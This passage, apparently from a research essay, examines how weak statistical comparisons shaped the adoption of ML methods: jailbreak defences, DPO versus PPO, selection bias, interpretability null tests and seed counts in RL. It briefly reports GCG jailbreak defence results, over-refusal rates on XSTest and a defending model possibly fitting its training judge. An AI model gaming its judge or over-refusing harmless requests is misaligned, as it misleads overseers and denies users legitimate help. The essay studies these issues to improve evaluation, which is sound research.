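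The judge in the main safety table also supplied the reward during training, so the defending model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. As a check, two other judges scored the same models, and DACE kept its advantage over MAGIC.

The claim that DACE doesn't make models refuse too much is less well supported. The Llama model answered 89.4% of XSTest's harmless requests with DACE and 93.2% with MAGIC. The paper calls such differences marginal, but this one is almost as large as the gap between o1 and Claude. With only 250 prompts, the test can't show either that the difference is real or that it is negligible.

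Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, took a different approach and strengthened the parts of a model that already produce refusals:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by a single word, which made one harmful and the other harmless. They then looked for *attention heads*, components that carry information between words, that paid more attention to the harmful word.
2. They compared the model's internal activity when it refused with its activity when it helped, and found the heads and neurons that pushed it towards refusing.
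3. They multiplied the output of all these components by constants, without any further training.

Averaged over six models, the share of safe answers under GCG attacks rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. The gain held up over five generation seeds on all six models. The average gain of 26.5 points is also large compared with the noise from prompts, since its standard error would be at most about 7 points even with only 100 prompts.

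Safety improved on all six models, which gives a p-value of 0.031 in a sign test if each model counts as one observation. This is useful evidence that the approach works on more than one kind of model, and most defence papers lack such evidence.

The generation seeds changed only the random choice of words in the answers, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with new attack strings or with different prompt pairs for choosing the components. But because the method involves no training, it avoids the variation between training seeds that was a major problem for RepNoise. It still has a practical weakness, because about three in ten answers under attack were unsafe.

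Repetition can also confirm some of a method's gains and reverse others. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) presents another defence that changes weights without training. One of its tests measures how often a model stays honest, compared with the same model under a rival method. The main table used one answer per item. The researchers later generated two more with new seeds and pooled all three:

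| Model | Lead in honest answers, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7.8 | 3.9 to 11.5 |
| Llama | 5.5 | 2.3 to 8.8 |
| Phi | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | −0.6 to 3.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −7.0 | −10.9 to −2.9 |

On Falcon, Llama and Phi, the method's lead ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points depending on the model and seed, and three of the six intervals from the new seeds included zero. Someone who had seen only one of those three intervals might have concluded that the method did nothing. The pooled results confirm the lead on all three models, though it is smaller than in the main table. On OLMo, the pooled results show that the method was worse than prompting the model to be honest, which was unclear from the first seed.

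## How far weak comparisons explain which methods were adopted

A method that became popular after a weak comparison may have become popular for other reasons. To attribute its adoption to the comparison's weakness, someone would have to show that the comparison had too few runs, prompts or tasks to support its conclusion, that people relied on it when they chose the method, and that a stronger comparison would have led them to choose something else. Arithmetic can often settle the first point, but the other two depend on people's reasons, which researchers rarely write down.

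SAEs meet these conditions only in part. The early claim that SAE probes beat ordinary ones rested on a single dataset, but probably few researchers relied on it, because they already liked SAEs for their seemingly interpretable features. Google DeepMind's team did give SAEs lower priority after larger comparisons, which suggests that better evidence might have redirected some effort earlier. RepNoise, a defence, owed much of its apparent strength to one seed. Later teams used it as a baseline, which is not the same as choosing it to protect a model. TAR, another defence, fails the third condition because it still outperformed its rivals after its developers corrected the seeds.

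### DPO and PPO

DPO and PPO, two ways of training a language model on human preferences, make a better test case. Many developers adopted DPO, the newer method, and other researchers later repeated the comparison between DPO and PPO.

Both methods start from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), developers first train a *reward model* to predict these choices. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, while limiting how far it changes from the model it started as.

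Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward r, the ideal model gives each answer a probability π proportional to π_ref × e^(r ÷ β), where π_ref is the starting model's probability and β sets the penalty for drifting. Rearranging this gives the reward as β × log(π ÷ π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt, so DPO can train the language model directly on the stored pairs by minimising:

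−log σ(β × [log(π(better) ÷ π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π_ref(worse))])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In effect, training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. When models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same amount of drift. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On dialogue, they could not get a public PPO model to beat an untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO.

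The summary result is the closest thing to a direct comparison on a realistic task, but it is weak evidence. Telling 61% from 57% with 80% power takes about 2,370 prompts per method, or half that if the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, and the main results report no repeated training runs for this task. People also compared the two methods' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 64% if the responses were independent, but several people judged some of the same pairs. Which method GPT-4 preferred depended on the wording of its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't.

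### What the reruns found

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier researchers had run PPO badly. They tested this on dialogue and on programming problems. The table shows the share of problems from one programming benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
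|---|---|---|---|
| Copying correct solutions only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO, on the model's own answers | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO, tuned | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

DPO easily beats basic PPO but clearly loses to a tuned version that rescales the training signal, uses larger batches, and lets the reference model slowly follow the model in training. Comparing DPO with basic PPO over more seeds would not have corrected the ranking.

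Tuning doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage over DPO. On dialogue, even basic PPO scored 0.706 on an independent reward model, against 0.611 for DPO, and tuning raised PPO only to 0.718. Xu, Fu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the data show only that people prefer the first to the second, and the starting model never gives the third. DPO's loss is as low as possible once the second answer has zero probability, so the trained model could end up giving the third answer 90% of the time. PPO rules this out because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

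Their own comparison may be unfair in the other direction. On a harder set of programming problems, the model solved 15.2% before ordinary DPO training and 0.0% after it. A score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of DPO. Their tables also give only one score per method, without error bars.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks.

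| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO won on all five, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues report a significant paired t-test, and a t-test on these five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. (A sign-flip test could not have reached significance with five pairs.)

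PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO led on safety by an average of 0.2 points. DPO also led by 2.5 points on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, since DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

Some of PPO's advantage over DPO may come from its training data. PPO learns from answers the model writes during training, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed collection, so comparing the two methods partly compares two kinds of data. The 2025 paper *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used DPO's training rule throughout and changed only whether the answers were fresh. Over three seeds, fresh answers gave better results for the same number of training steps.

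### Why developers chose DPO

The original comparison meets the first condition because it was too weak to rank the two methods on realistic tasks. The evidence on the second is indirect. Ivison and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity among open-source developers to its ease of implementation and use, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also stresses its simplicity and stability. These are researchers' impressions, and the evidence includes no developer's own account of the decision.

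The impressions are plausible, because PPO has more stages and usually needs another network to estimate future reward. More can also go wrong with it. When Ivison and colleagues changed the mix of prompts for PPO on a Llama 3 model, its average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, well below DPO's 64.1. The same change lowered a Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points.

Xu, Fu and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful products at the time, were trained with PPO. This is weak evidence that leading laboratories had rejected DPO, because ChatGPT was released before DPO was published.

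The third condition mostly fails. Rafailov and colleagues claimed only that DPO matched or beat existing methods and was much simpler. A developer who wanted the simpler method needed it to be about as good, and in the later comparison DPO scored within about a point of PPO on general chat tasks. A better comparison in 2023 would probably have changed few decisions to adopt DPO. It might have changed more for programming, where tuned PPO did far better.

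### Picking the best of ten

Weak comparisons can also influence adoption before anyone publishes them. Suppose a team tries ten equally good variants of a method and runs each once. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the variants' shared mean. If the team also runs an equally good baseline once, the best variant has a ten in eleven chance of beating it.

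This can happen without cheating, and a reader who sees only the winning variant can't detect it. If that variant were run again, it would on average score no better than the other nine. Running each variant five times would shrink the winner's expected lead to 1.4 points.

Choosing among runs has a similar effect. Henderson and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that some researchers trained a method several times and reported only the top few runs. Averaging the best five of ten runs adds 0.74 standard deviations to the score, or 1.5 points here.

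If the ten variants really are equally good, adopting the lucky one does little harm unless it costs more to run. The harm comes when a better method loses, or when a complicated method replaces an equally good simple one. Suppose instead that the variants differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the noise is still 2 points per run. The winner's score will be 3.4 points above average, but its true quality only 0.7 points above. The team has made a useful choice, but publishing the winning score would greatly exaggerate the variant's value.

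### When a small comparison is enough

That example also contains the best defence of small comparisons. A team deciding what to work on next needs only to choose well more often than not, which doesn't require proof. If one method is better by one standard deviation, the team would pick it 76% of the time from a single run of each method, and 94% of the time from five runs of each. A t-test on those same five runs would be significant only 28% of the time, so a team that acted only on significant results would usually ignore good information.

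Wrong choices also tend to do little harm, since they are most likely when the methods perform similarly. If the gap between two methods is two standard deviations, comparing one run of each identifies the better method 92% of the time.

With a fixed budget, running each variant only once can even be sensible. The next table continues the example, in which true quality varies by 1 point and runs vary by 2 points.

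| Variants tried | Runs of each | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 points |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 points |
| 2 | 5 | 0.42 points |

Testing two variants thoroughly ranks them more reliably, but leaves eight others untried, one of which is probably better. This reasoning slightly overstates the case for breadth because it assumes that new variants are as promising as the first few and take no effort to invent.

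Researchers do use small comparisons to choose methods. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared four alternatives with standard DPO on two review-writing tasks. None was consistently better, so the researchers had no reason to switch and kept standard DPO for the rest of their experiments. Two tasks are too few to show that the alternatives are worse in general.

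Choosing a method from a single run becomes a problem when the choice is treated as a finding. In the example above, a team that compares one run of each method picks the worse one 24% of the time, and it may never return to a method it drops after one unlucky run. If the team publishes the ranking, others may drop the method too. A team can guard against this with little extra compute by running all ten variants once, choosing two or three, and running those again with new seeds alongside the baseline. The published comparison should use only the new runs, because luck in the first round can't inflate their results.

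### Other reasons a method catches on

Running more seeds would not rule out several of the other explanations, of which a weak baseline is probably the most common. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated running robot with the same settings. Over five runs each, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A team that compared its new method with the third implementation could report a very large improvement over "TRPO", and repeating the comparison would confirm it. Tuned and basic PPO differ in much the same way.

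An invalid measure can also influence the direction of research across a whole field, as reconstruction scores did for SAEs, especially when the measure takes little compute and scores on it are easy to improve.

Ease of use seems to explain DPO's success better than its benchmark scores do, and it may help explain PPO's earlier success too. Henderson and colleagues compared PPO with three other algorithms on four simulated robots. TRPO came first on three of the robots, while PPO came second on three and third on the other. Yet PPO became the usual choice for training language models on preferences. Henderson and colleagues also found PPO and TRPO the most stable of the four algorithms, and a developer might reasonably value stability over ranking first more often. This evidence is only suggestive, because controlling simulated robots is very different from training chatbots.

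Released code is hard to separate from ease of use as a reason for adoption. It makes a method easier to adopt and to include as a baseline, which makes the method better known. But released code can also hurt a method, as when Rafailov and colleagues could not get good answers from a public PPO model.

A leading laboratory's example probably matters most when few others can afford to run the experiment themselves. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the history of GRPO, a method that drops one of the networks PPO needs. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO to cut training costs, and DeepSeek's R1 model then showed how much reasoning a model could learn from reward alone. R1's success made GRPO famous, but it does not show that GRPO is better than PPO, because DeepSeek might have done as well with PPO.

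These explanations overlap, and DPO alone can't separate them, because it was easy to use, came with encouraging results and was soon used to train well-known models. A real test would compare how many people adopted each of many methods that had similar early evidence but differed in how easy they were to use or whether they were released with code.

### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes a further difficulty in interpretability. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

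Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods often find explanations in networks that have nothing to explain. They distinguish four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

| Problem | What happens | Would more data or seeds help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed or dataset, or nobody corrected for many tests | Mostly yes |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | No |
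| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | No |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | No |

Only the first is a problem of small samples. For some of the others, they propose a test against random networks:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record how well the explanation scores.
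2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and do the same again. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as well, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network to find out what that part contributes.

They tried this with probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but did not significantly beat probes on 100 random networks at any layer. With the usual 5% threshold, at least five of the random networks must have matched the trained one at each layer. This can happen because a random network still produces different activity for different words, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. Probes for parts of speech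 beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

A third experiment was more encouraging. Méloux and colleagues predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of a small model, Pythia-160M, and compared the results with those from versions that kept the trained word representations but had random layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. The model had learned something about geography beyond what was in its word representations, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

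Random networks don't solve non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem. Suppose a network has two components, each able to produce a certain behaviour alone. One researcher claims that the first component is responsible, and another claims the second is. Each switches off everything else and finds that the behaviour survives. Testing more prompts will support both claims equally, because both predict the same result. The researchers need a different experiment, such as switching off only the first component. The behaviour continues, which rules out the first explanation, and switching off only the second component rules out the other.

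The logic is sound, but it is less clear how often this causes problems in practice. The BERT experiments mainly show a mismatch between what a probe measures and what people conclude from it. The evidence that incompatible explanations are common comes largely from earlier work on circuits and very small networks. Incompatible explanations also matter less for some adoption decisions. A developer who wants a probe to flag harmful requests needs it to work on new requests, but doesn't need to know which explanation of the model is true.

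Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from their requirements. This exemption is consistent with the defence of small comparisons, provided that someone later tests the hypotheses properly.

### Reinforcement learning after Henderson

Researchers had this argument earlier in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Colas and colleagues, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017, including their own, had used five or fewer random seeds. Better statistical advice followed within a few years, so the field gives some indication of what advice alone can achieve.

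Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) write in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that few researchers had adopted the more rigorous methods, and that highly cited papers commonly used one, three or five seeds. But the papers they cite for this date from 2015 to 2018, so most could not have responded to the criticism. They also surveyed 144 empirical papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 91% compared the performance of methods, but they didn't count how many seeds the papers used.

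Their calculations are more informative. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew small samples and checked how often bootstrap intervals contained the true scores. When all tasks had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only somewhere between 50 and 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. That is far more than the ten or so runs that were enough for interquartile means on Atari games, partly because the intervals had to be right for all eight algorithms at once.

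Few groups can afford to run a large experiment 100 times. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely less on comparisons between methods and do more experiments on why a method works. Of the papers surveyed, 35% already included such an experiment. These experiments can be small because researchers can choose questions that a small experiment will answer.

Some recent papers do report uncertainty more carefully:

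| Paper | Seeds | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|
| *RL-IF* (2026) | At least 3 | Standard errors |
| *CIG* (2026) | 5 | Bootstrap intervals around interquartile means |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | 10 | 99% confidence intervals |
| *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) | 50, paired | Bootstrap intervals |

Four papers are too few to show what is typical. *CIG* calls its intervals the "community accepted way" to report results, which suggests that the statistical advice has had some influence. But it used only five seeds, the same number as Henderson and colleagues. The paper that used 50 seeds could do so more easily because several of its learners were simple tables rather than neural networks.

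Reinforcement learning on language models makes the problem harder because each run takes much more compute. Verma estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per method, and a 5-point gain about 16. These figures imply that scores vary by about 5 points between runs. Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors, and found that even the evaluation had been too small, because a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500. Adding test samples takes much less compute than training another 98 models, so reporting habits will probably keep improving faster than the number of runs grows.
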